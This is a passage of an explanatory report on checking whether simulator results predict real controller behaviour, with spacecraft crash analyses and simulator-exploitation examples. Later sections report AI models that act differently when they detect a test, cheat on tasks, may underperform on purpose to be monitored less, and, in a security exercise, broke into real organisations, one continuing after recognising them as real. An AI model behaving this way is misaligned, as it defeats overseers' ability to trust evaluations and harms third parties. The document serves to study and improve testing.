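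The inquiry also blamed the software's handling of the flag, weak planning for faults and poor management of suppliers. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when accepting the sensor, and Tolker-Nielsen calls that duration the fundamental cause of the crash. The project was short of money throughout, so it gave up backup electronics. It was also under strong pressure not to miss a launch opportunity, because those for Mars come only every 26 months.

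If the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded even though the parachute model was wrong. The next mission was due to use a model derived from it. One successful physical run is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is right, because the run may have succeeded despite a simulator error that will matter next time.

### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground fell away and its measured altitude suddenly rose by about 3 kilometres. The measurement was correct, but the software had a filter to protect against a broken sensor. The filter rejected altitudes too far from the software's own estimate, so the software ignored the sensor from then on.

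According to ispace (2023), the software's altitude estimate reached zero when the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The lander kept descending at less than a metre per second until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

The company had run many landing simulations, but it changed the landing site after the main design review in February 2021. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that, according to ispace's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, the company chose the final site only about a month before launch, after extensive testing for an earlier site on a plain. On a plain, a sudden jump of 3 kilometres would suggest a broken sensor, so those simulations gave no reason to doubt the filter.

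This failure differed from Schiaparelli's. ispace's simulations used real terrain data, so the simulator could probably have represented the crater rim, but the company says its simulations didn't adequately include the terrain along the new route. It also identifies the software design and the late change of site as causes, so better simulation alone may not have been enough. This account comes from ispace itself, not an independent inquiry, though it is fairly frank.

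A second ispace lander crashed in June 2025, and Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports problems with its speed and an altitude sensor. Those details aren't enough to tell whether its simulations were at fault.

All three spacecraft gave too much weight to an internal estimate when better information was available. DART's low gain favoured its estimate over measurements, Schiaparelli's software allowed for errors in the radar but not in its own orientation estimate, and Hakuto-R's filter rejected a correct altitude reading. Wherever a controller must choose between an estimate and a measurement, engineers should test it with a wrong estimate and a correct measurement, and the reverse.

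### Listing the assumptions

The table shows what the controllers and their tests had in common. The engineers had to choose from thousands of possible tests, so the ones in the last column were less obvious then than they are now.

| Spacecraft | Assumption in the controller | Same assumption in the tests | A test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | The receiver's velocity is accurate enough for a reset | The simulated receiver measures velocity perfectly | Add an error to the simulated velocity |
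| Schiaparelli | The rotation sensor stays within its range | The parachute inflates without violent disturbances | Keep the simulated sensor at its limit for a second |
| Hakuto-R | A sudden altitude jump means a broken sensor | The ground along the route has no jump that large | Fly the simulated lander over the crater rim |

To find such assumptions before an accident, a team can work through the controller's code:

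1. List every sensor value that the controller reads and every physical constant that it contains.
2. Record where each assumption about them came from, such as a measurement, a data sheet or somebody's estimate.
3. Find the matching assumption in the simulator and record its source too.
4. Mark every pair that has the same source, and every assumption for which nobody can name one.
5. Measure the marked items, starting with those that could do the most damage.

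Checking the code matters because people's memories may be out of date. Most of the DART team would have said that the controller didn't use the receiver's velocity. Searching the code for every place that read this value would have shown that it did.

Copied code deserves particular attention. On Schiaparelli, the model of the navigation algorithm contained a sign error, and a subcontractor copied it into the flight software, so the model and the software agreed perfectly. The sign error had no effect on the crash, because the large angular error would have been just as bad in the other direction.

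A list like this won't contain assumptions that nobody recognises as assumptions. To find those, it helps to ask someone who has operated a similar machine what surprised them.

### Getting a second model

A separate team can build another simulator, or at least review the existing one. JPL's parachute model is good evidence that this can work, because it showed the sensor exceeding its limit, which the project's own model had not led anyone to expect. But JPL ran its model after the crash, when everyone knew where to look, and had flight experience from Mars that the Schiaparelli team lacked.

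Tolker-Nielsen recommended asking JPL to review the parachute model for the next mission and having suppliers validate the models of their own equipment. Schiaparelli's main contractor had itself written the model of the rotation sensor, although the supplier was better placed to know how long the flag lasted. NASA also recommended checking simulation models as rigorously as flight software.

For most projects, building a second copy of everything would be a poor use of money. A small independent model of one dangerous moment is often enough. For the next Mars mission, the inquiry suggested representing the parachute as a simple oscillating force that changes in strength and direction. This model only has to shake the simulated lander hard enough to test whether the controller can handle the motion, so it doesn't need to predict how a real parachute moves.

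### Injecting faults outside the expected range

Fault injection means giving the controller bad data or extreme conditions to see what it does. Engineers often test how it handles the complete failure of a part. According to NASA, DART's fault analyses concentrated on complete failures of navigation components and neglected components that still worked, but badly. Software can easily detect a GPS receiver that stops sending data, but it may miss one whose velocity readings are wrong by 0.6 metres per second.

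A useful test for DART would have been to raise the simulated velocity error gradually from zero to the 2 metres per second that the requirements allowed. The engineers wouldn't have needed to know the actual error to run this test. Schiaparelli's engineers could have held the simulated rotation reading at its maximum for 15 milliseconds, then 150, then a full second.

The range of values in a fault test should come from what the hardware can physically produce, or from a written requirement. If the engineers who made the original assumption choose the range based on what they expect to happen, they will probably build that assumption into the fault test as well.

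Random variation isn't a substitute for these tests. Suppose a failure occurs only when five independent conditions are each in the worst 5% of their range. The chance of drawing that combination in one run is

$$0.05^5 \approx \frac{1}{3{,}200{,}000},$$

so 10,000 Monte Carlo runs have only about a 0.3% chance of including it. A worst-case test sets all five conditions to their limits in a single run. That run can be unfairly harsh, since the combination may be practically impossible, and a team that designed for every such case might never finish. But it is worth knowing whether the controller fails gently or drops its parachute 3.7 kilometres up.

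Fault injection should also include correct data that looks wrong, because safety checks contain assumptions of their own. After Schiaparelli crashed, the inquiry recommended sensible checks in the flight software, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a jump from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within a second. The first would have caught Schiaparelli's error. But six years later, Hakuto-R crashed because a filter against implausible altitude changes rejected correct readings.

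A backup system also needs to be checked for mistakes it shares with the main controller. The collision avoidance system on the DART spacecraft could not correct a navigation error that it shared with the rest of the controller. NASA recommended that future spacecraft detect collisions with sensors completely independent of the main navigation sensors. During tests, engineers can corrupt the main navigation data and check that the backup still stops the spacecraft.

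### Testing with real sensors

Testing a real sensor can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to inject. For Schiaparelli's rotation sensor, the test could have been as simple as spinning it on a fast turntable beyond its measurement limit and timing how long its saturation flag stayed on. Engineers could then have put the measured time into the simulator.

Testers can check a GPS receiver by using equipment that generates the satellite signals a moving spacecraft would receive, then comparing the velocity the receiver reports with the velocity they programmed. NASA concluded that adequate testing of the DART spacecraft after the late gain change would have revealed the problem. The tests the team skipped would have used the flight hardware and software.

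Schiaparelli's test bench shows that including the real sensor helps only if someone makes it measure something and its readings reach the controller while the loop is running. Even then, the test checks only assumptions about the sensor. Testing it on a turntable can show how long a flag lasts, but not how violently a parachute will shake the lander.

### How independent a second model really is

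Separate teams can still make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested an idea for making software more reliable. Several people write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently.

Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

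Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the mistakes involved geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. Using programmers from two universities did little to prevent shared mistakes, since all the shared faults the researchers examined appeared in versions from both.

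Students wrote all the programs, which were short and solved the same problem. Supporters of the method argued that a stricter development process would have prevented the shared failures. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had demonstrated this, and that a NASA study of 20 other programs had also found that failures were not independent.

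Majority voting still helped. The average version failed about 700 times per million tests, and the average group of three failed about 40 times. Multiplying the failure rates, as if the versions failed independently, would give only about one failure per million for the group.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They accepted 48 versions in three programming languages and found 429 tests on which at least two versions failed, compared with an expected 115. Many of the faulty versions drew a circle through all three points even when a smaller circle could contain them.

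Voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures per million, nearly the same as a typical faulty version. Voting removed mistakes made by only one version but few of the mistakes that versions shared.

These experiments compared programs that do the same job. A simulator and a controller do different jobs, so their figures don't apply directly, but the human causes of shared mistakes probably do. In their reply, Knight and Leveson argue that people who prepare test data are likely to make the same errors as the programmers. A simulator also produces test data, and its builders often work from the same documents as the controller's designers.

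A short formula shows how much a shared blind spot can cost. If two reviewers each miss a fraction $q$ of the hazards, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the fraction that both miss is

$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q).$$

If two reviewers each miss 10% of mistakes, they will both miss the same 1% if their misses are independent, but 5.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Butler and Finelli argued that tests can't establish that backup programs fail independently at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. The same limit applies to reviewers, so a team should not multiply their miss rates and present the result as a safety figure.

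Shared mistakes are a particular concern when AI models write both the controller and its simulator. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Majority voting among the programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if they had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote them all. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so switching to a better model may not provide much independence.

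Using models from different developers should help somewhat. But *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no external specification can only check the code against itself, which is much like testing a controller against its own assumptions. A specification helps only if it is correct. One that described a perfect receiver would have been little help to DART's navigation team.

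When a project pays for a second simulator, independent data is therefore probably the most useful form of independence. The second team should get its own measurements of the tyres, sensors or parachute, preferably from people who haven't seen the first team's values. If both simulators disagree with the controller, the measurements will help show which one to correct.

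## How to tell whether the controller has adapted to the simulator

A simulator will contain some errors however carefully a team measures the plant, and how much they matter depends partly on how the team developed the controller. If engineers designed it on paper and then simulated it, a random error is about as likely to make it look worse as better. If they trained it in the simulator, or kept the version that scored best there, they also selected for a controller that benefits from the errors. That controller has adapted to the simulator, and part of its score depends on things the physical plant doesn't do.

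### Picking the best simulated score

Suppose a team has 100 controllers, each of which would succeed in 90% of physical runs. Errors in the simulator's model shift each controller's simulated success rate up or down, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The average simulated rate is still 90%, but the team picks the controller with the highest. If the shifts are normally distributed, the highest of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen controller succeeds in about 95% of simulated runs. It still succeeds in only 90% of physical runs, so it fails about twice as often as it did in simulation.

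| Controllers compared | Average simulated score of the best | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 10 | 93.1% | 90% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 96.5% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | 90% |

More runs don't solve this. With 225 runs per controller, luck adds further variation with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the best score averages about 97%. A million runs each would remove nearly all of the luck, but the best score would only fall to 95%, because every run contains the same model error.

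Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. The proof that it can't be negative is short. Let $J(\theta)$ be the true score of controller $\theta$, and $\hat J(\theta)$ its simulated score, which is correct on average. The best simulated score is at least as high as that of any particular controller:

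$$\max_{\theta'}\hat J(\theta') \ge \hat J(\theta).$$

Averaging both sides over the simulator's possible errors gives

$$E\!\left[\max_{\theta'}\hat J(\theta')\right] \ge J(\theta).$$

This holds for every controller, including the one that is truly best. So even if the simulator's errors cancel out on average, when the controller with the best score is chosen, that score tends to be too optimistic.

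Picking the winner still makes sense if the controllers really differ. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$ and the model errors one of $\sigma_b$, the winner keeps on average a share

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

of its simulated lead. With 2 points for each, the best of 100 scores about 97% in simulation and 93.5% in reality, so half of its lead is genuine. The team could discount the score accordingly, but it needs physical runs to estimate $\sigma_b$.

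A controller can adapt to the simulator without machine learning. Engineers who adjust a steering gain by hand and keep each change that raises the simulated score are also selecting for performance in the simulator. In three years of debugging, they may try thousands of versions.

### Controllers that exploit simulator faults

Training software does the same thing much more thoroughly. It tries huge numbers of small changes and keeps those that raise the score, even if the improvement comes from a bug. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the best designs with random changes.

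In the 1990s Karl Sims used such an algorithm to evolve simulated swimming creatures. Some of them twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator computed motion with Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each time step. For a part that swings like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

$$1+\omega^2\Delta t^2,$$

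where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second and $\Delta t$ is the time step. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings once every three seconds gains about 4% in energy each second, which is easy to overlook. At three swings a second, its energy grows about 33-fold each second. These are simplified figures, but they show why the simulator could work well for ordinary movements and still reward twitching.

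In 1997, the researcher Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The software had produced forces too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero and gave the software a perfect score for stopping the aircraft gently.

Researchers chose these stories because they were surprising, so they don't show how often such things happen. The collection also describes a circuit that evolved on a real chip but worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on quirks in how that chip had been made. Physical tests can therefore mislead too, so a controller tuned on one physical machine should have to pass its tests on another.

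Newer simulators can have faults that are harder to spot, because some are neural networks that predict a robot's next state from recorded data. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking controllers inside such networks and then tested them in a conventional physics simulator. In one set of tests, controllers that fell in at most 0.2% of runs inside the networks fell in all 80 runs in the physics simulator. This may be partly because the recording Singh used to train new networks contained no falls, and a network can hardly learn to predict something it has no examples of.

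Making the networks more accurate didn't reliably help. Singh adjusted 18 copies of a published network with new data, and all of them predicted the robot's motion better than the original, one step and eight steps ahead, but controllers trained in 13 of them still failed. Singh worked alone and built the physics simulator by hand. He used no physical robot, so this is evidence about two kinds of simulator and doesn't show how a real robot would behave.

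*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal, in which controller A scores higher than controller B in the model but does worse in reality. The Munich model car produced such a reversal in its hard scenario. Adaptation to the simulator can't explain that result, because the car's end-to-end network had learned from real images. Engineers can therefore infer from a reversal that the simulator is misleading, but they can't infer the cause from the reversal alone.

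To check for adaptation, the team can save the controller at several stages of training and test each version outside the training simulator, preferably on the physical machine. Suppose the simulated success rate rises from 80% to 90% and then to 98%, while the physical rate rises from 74% to 83% and then falls to 71%. Only the first improvement carried over to the machine. The 83% version is the better candidate, but the team should confirm its score with fresh runs, because the highest of several scores may be partly luck.

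Engineers can also look for impossible physics in the logs. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a robot that put a can down correctly. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single time step, though no part of the robot was touching it. The simulator caused the jump, but the benchmark recorded a failure. The researchers' program, SimuGuard, flags objects that start moving faster than gravity or the robot's contact can explain. It then replays the run exactly, and again with one simulation setting changed.

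That example is a false alarm, but the same check is also worth running when a controller succeeds. If halving the time step makes the controller fail, its earlier success may have depended on the simulator's arithmetic.

A more aggressive test is to train a controller to find faults in the simulator. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that optimising against a learned simulator can reveal errors that passive validation misses. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), from Google Research, treats this as a game in which one side looks for the controller whose simulated and real scores differ most, and the other improves the simulator. Measuring the real score requires data from the real system, so the method is easy to use only where such data already exist.

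### Scenarios withheld from developers

A controller can also adapt to particular test scenarios. If developers have replayed the same 500 junctions for two years, the controller may handle those junctions well and others badly. To find out, someone outside the team can keep a second set of junctions secret and compare the controller's scores on the two sets.

The secret set becomes less reliable the more it is used. Suppose it contains 225 scenarios and the team submits 100 versions of a controller, each with a true pass rate of 90%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so the best version will score about 95%. Running the set rarely, returning only a single score, and replacing the scenarios after a few uses all help.

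Withheld scenarios won't expose a fault that affects every scenario in the same way. A controller that profits from a missing engine delay will profit from it at the secret junctions too. The secret set should therefore differ in more than the road layout. Muratore and colleagues applied the idea to the simulator itself, using variants with different masses, friction and delays:

1. Draw some variants at random and train a candidate controller on them.
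2. Draw new variants and train several reference controllers on those, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and the references on the new variants, with the same starting positions and sensor noise.
4. Work out how far the candidate falls behind on average, and put an upper confidence limit on that figure.
5. If the limit is too high, start again with more variants.

The candidate has never run on the new variants, so a large shortfall suggests that it has adapted to the old ones. The test requires many training runs, 105 for 20 reference controllers and five rounds. The confidence limit is also valid only if the real machine resembles the variants the simulator can produce, which the researchers acknowledge nobody can guarantee.

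### A second simulator

Testing the controller in another simulator is cheaper, and roboticists often do it. The humanoid-robot pipeline in *Booster Lab* (2026) runs each trained controller in two simulators, MuJoCo and then Webots, before running it on the robot.

Testing the controller in a second simulator can reveal an unrealistic setting in the first. According to *SKooP* (2026), the training simulator Isaac Gym by default gives the rotating parts of a robot's motors no inertia, and using the same setting in a second simulator, MuJoCo, causes failure. With a small inertia in MuJoCo, the four-legged robot stopped failing, but it followed turning commands less accurately than in Isaac Gym.

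A lower score in the second simulator doesn't prove adaptation, since the second one may simply be harder. Testing in both directions separates the two explanations. *UniLab* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which controllers trained on each of two physics engines run on both, with 100 runs per combination. Invented results might look like this:

| | Tested in simulator A | Tested in simulator B |
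|---|---|---|
| Trained in A | 98% | 80% |
| Trained in B | 81% | 97% |

Each controller does best in the simulator where it trained, which suggests adaptation. If the controller trained in B had scored 97% in A and 82% in B, the more likely explanation would be that B is harder. A hundred runs are enough to detect gaps this large, but at a success rate of 90% the standard error is 3 points, so small gaps can't be distinguished from chance.

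It also helps to repeat the original result in the same simulator before trying another. *PhySA* (2026) reports that one training run in MuJoCo cut a simulated humanoid's joint acceleration by 59.5%. Three more runs in MuJoCo averaged a cut of only 7.2%, and three in the simulator Isaac averaged 2.2%. Neither average was statistically significant. Without the repeat runs in MuJoCo, the researchers might have attributed the drop from 59.5% to 2.2% to the change of simulator, when the first result was mostly luck.

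Success in a second simulator is weaker evidence than some researchers claim. *GBC* (2025) concludes that its controller "is not overfitted" to the training simulator because it transferred successfully to MuJoCo. The transfer does rule out dependence on faults that MuJoCo lacks, but both simulators could still model the motors as new or leave out the same delay. A second simulator is more useful if somebody has already checked it against hardware, like the one to which the learned behaviour was transferred in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026).

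### Varying the simulator during training

Domain randomisation changes the simulator throughout training to keep the controller from adapting to it. The robot might be 5% heavier in one run and have less friction in the next. Behaviour that works with only one set of values gets little reward, so training favours behaviour that works across the whole range. The tokamak and drone teams used forms of this method.

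Muratore and colleagues trained some controllers in a simulator set only to the manufacturer's values and others in simulators with randomised values. They then ran the controllers, without further training, on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. The controllers trained only on the manufacturer's values had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the machines they failed in 38 of 40 runs with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. The controllers trained with randomised values succeeded in most runs.

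That is strong evidence for randomisation on these two machines, although it doesn't prove that the failed controllers had exploited a fault. They may just have been tuned for the wrong friction, which the researchers consider a possible explanation for the failures with the ball. With the pole, all the controllers did worse on the machine than in simulation. The researchers suspected effects that the simulator left out, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear.

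Tests that vary a simulator's parameters can miss this problem if the range excludes the real value. The lane-keeping controller described earlier is stable only if its gain $k$ times the delay $T$ is below 1.57. Suppose the car's actual delay is 0.2 seconds, but engineers vary the simulated delay only between 0 and 0.1 seconds. A controller with $k=10$ passes every test, because $kT$ never exceeds 1, but it swings out of control on the car, where $kT$ is 2. If the tests included delays up to 0.3 seconds, a controller would need $k$ below about 5.2 to pass them all, which would also keep it stable on the car.

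Training a controller across widely varied simulator settings makes it slower. In Muratore and colleagues' simulations, a training method that concentrates on the worst variants produced somewhat worse performance under normal conditions but better performance in difficult ones, such as low friction. If a team makes the range of every setting extremely wide, the controller may become too cautious, or the task may become impossible for any controller to learn.

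Engineers usually choose the ranges by judgement and trial and error. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) instead adjusts them according to how well the trained controller performs on the physical machine, and tests this method on a swinging pendulum and a robot that catches a ball in a cup. This should give better ranges, but every adjustment requires physical runs, and that machine no longer provides an independent test of the controller.

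*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a controller trained with randomisation has an average loss per step from not knowing the real parameters that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. But the proof assumes that the real environment is one of the simulated variants. Randomising mass and friction won't produce standing water, so the missing-hazard calculation still applies to any hazard that no variant contains.

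### AI systems that recognise a test

A controller's good results in simulation may not predict its real behaviour, even if the simulator has no faults, because the controller may behave differently when it is being tested. The evidence comes from language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) and agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks). Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

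Suppose an agent would do something harmful in 1% of tasks, but behaves well whenever it detects a test, and it detects 90% of tests. If $f$ is its underlying failure rate and $d$ the share of tests it detects, the simulated failure rate is

$$f(1-d) = 1\% \times 10\% = 0.1\%.$$

Ten thousand simulated tasks will show about 10 failures instead of 100. Running a million will estimate the simulated failure rate more precisely, but that rate will still be too low. If the agent also mistakes a share $e$ of real tasks for tests, its real failure rate is $f(1-e)$, where $f$ is its failure rate on tasks it believes are real. With $f$ at 1% and $e$ at 20%, the real rate is 0.8%, still eight times the simulated rate of 0.1%.

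In principle, a team could correct the simulated failure rate by dividing it by $1-d$, where $d$ is the fraction of tests the agent detects. But if the agent detects 90% of its tests and the team thinks it detects half, a simulated rate of 0.1% would lead the team to estimate a failure rate of 0.2%, when the underlying rate is 1%. The calculation also assumes that the agent is equally likely to detect a test whether or not it would otherwise misbehave in it. If it is better at detecting the tests in which it would misbehave, the simulated rate will be even lower.

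### How often models recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from users. In tests, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks the situation is real.

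Counting such remarks misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it, so *EvalDetectBench* (2026) calls the count a lower bound. It also reports that models without written reasoning make such remarks less than 1% of the time. Researchers can instead show models transcripts and ask whether each comes from a test. The same paper describes an earlier benchmark with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which the best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. This score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* also found that results depend on how researchers word the questions and which model wrote the transcripts, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

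Researchers can also examine a model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used simple classifiers, called probes, on these signals to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The probes worked in all six models, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. Their success shows that the signals differ between the two kinds of prompt, but not that this difference affects what the model does.

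Anthropic has tried to make that connection in its newest published figures. In its automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading internal signals examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), citing the system card (the safety report published with a model), reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because nobody can correct the audit results without that information.

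A small experiment gives some idea of the possible effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

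OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction, with models doing worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how well six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six showed this gap. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and the real cases came from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

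How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. They succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, and 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings. When they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data, the rate was 22.8%, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen changed the prompts, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

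These results don't contradict peralice's, since the models and tasks were different. Together they mean that a model won't necessarily look safer when it detects a test. A practical check is to run the same tasks with several versions of the prompt, including some that suggest a test and some that suggest real use, and see whether the behaviour changes. This takes little work beyond the extra runs.

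Making tests more realistic should also help. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, even when the rest of the test comes from real conversations. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a team that replaces its model has to check again whether the environment seems realistic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

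### Recognition without intent

Recognising a test doesn't show that a model intends to deceive anyone. The model may notice the test and behave as it would have anyway. It may also mention a test because its training data contain many discussions of AI tests, or because the task looks artificial. Hsu and Arnesen's results fit this objection well, because a model that wanted to look safe would be unlikely to do worse when it noticed a test.

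An anecdote collected by Lehman and colleagues shows that selection can produce the same pattern in programs far too simple to intend anything. The researcher Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the program's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it had become faster. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

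Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by measuring the programs in the normal environment and deleting any that outpaced their ancestors.

The objection is therefore right about motives, but it doesn't make the test results reliable. Ofria's measurements were wrong even though nothing had tried to fool him. Intent matters more for predicting what the system will do next, because a system that was deliberately hiding its behaviour might also work around new safeguards. Kumari reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report discusses this possibility, including a model underperforming on purpose to be monitored less.

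The measurements of evaluation awareness above all concern language models. They are relevant to an agent like Luna, which runs a shop, although the tests involved other kinds of work. They are not evidence that the neural network in a driverless car or a tokamak recognises tests. Such a network can respond differently to simulated and real images, as the one in Munich did, but unfamiliarity with the images is enough to explain the difference.

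Engineers can train a small classifier to distinguish simulated sensor data from real data. If it succeeds, the data contains cues that the controller could also be using. Finding out whether the controller does use them would require a further test, such as removing the cues and checking whether its commands change.

### When a live system looks like a test

An agent can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between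 Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environment.

After OpenAI disclosed a similar case, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the incidents in six of them, four against the same organisation. Six in 141,006 isn't a useful estimate of how often such mistakes happen, because the rate depends on how many runs had an open connection and a real system that looked like the target.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what they took the situation to be:

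- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, where it ran on 15 real systems. Early on, its reasoning stated that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was in 2026, and never returned to the question.
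- An internal research model got into a company's application after failing to reach its intended target. For most of the run, it treated the systems it found as simulated. It later noticed that one had no connection with the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped.

Written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model, so this record of the models' beliefs may be incomplete. Anthropic says it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems mostly right for the runs in which a model believed everything was simulated, but less so for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

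Only the newest model stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns that these were three separate incidents, not a controlled comparison. The account comes from Anthropic itself, and press reports such as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) repeat it. At the time, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

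The models also ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic adds to its public products, which the company says would have blocked the behaviour. According to Anthropic, checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the runs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. These incidents involved language-model agents, so they aren't evidence that a physical controller would make the same mistake. But if a plant's controller is running in simulation while still wired to the real valves, disconnecting the valves is safer than relying on a setting that labels the run as a test.

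## How to measure whether simulation results predict real results

To measure how often a simulator gives misleading results, a team has to run the same scenarios in simulation and on the physical machine, then count how often the results agree. Comparing parts, looking for shared mistakes and checking for adaptation can show how a simulator might give misleading results, but not how often it does.

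### Planning and carrying out matched runs

Suppose a team wants to rely on simulation to test a warehouse robot that drives itself between shelves. A study based on matched runs would go like this:

1. Write down the claim. For example, "On dry concrete, at up to 2 metres per second, the simulator predicts whether the robot will get through an aisle without touching anything."
2. Choose the scenarios, the pass mark and the acceptable level of disagreement before seeing any results.
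3. Run each scenario both ways, with the same controller version, starting position and obstacles.
4. Repeat some scenarios several times on each side, to learn how much the results vary by themselves.
5. Compare the outcomes, using more than one measure.
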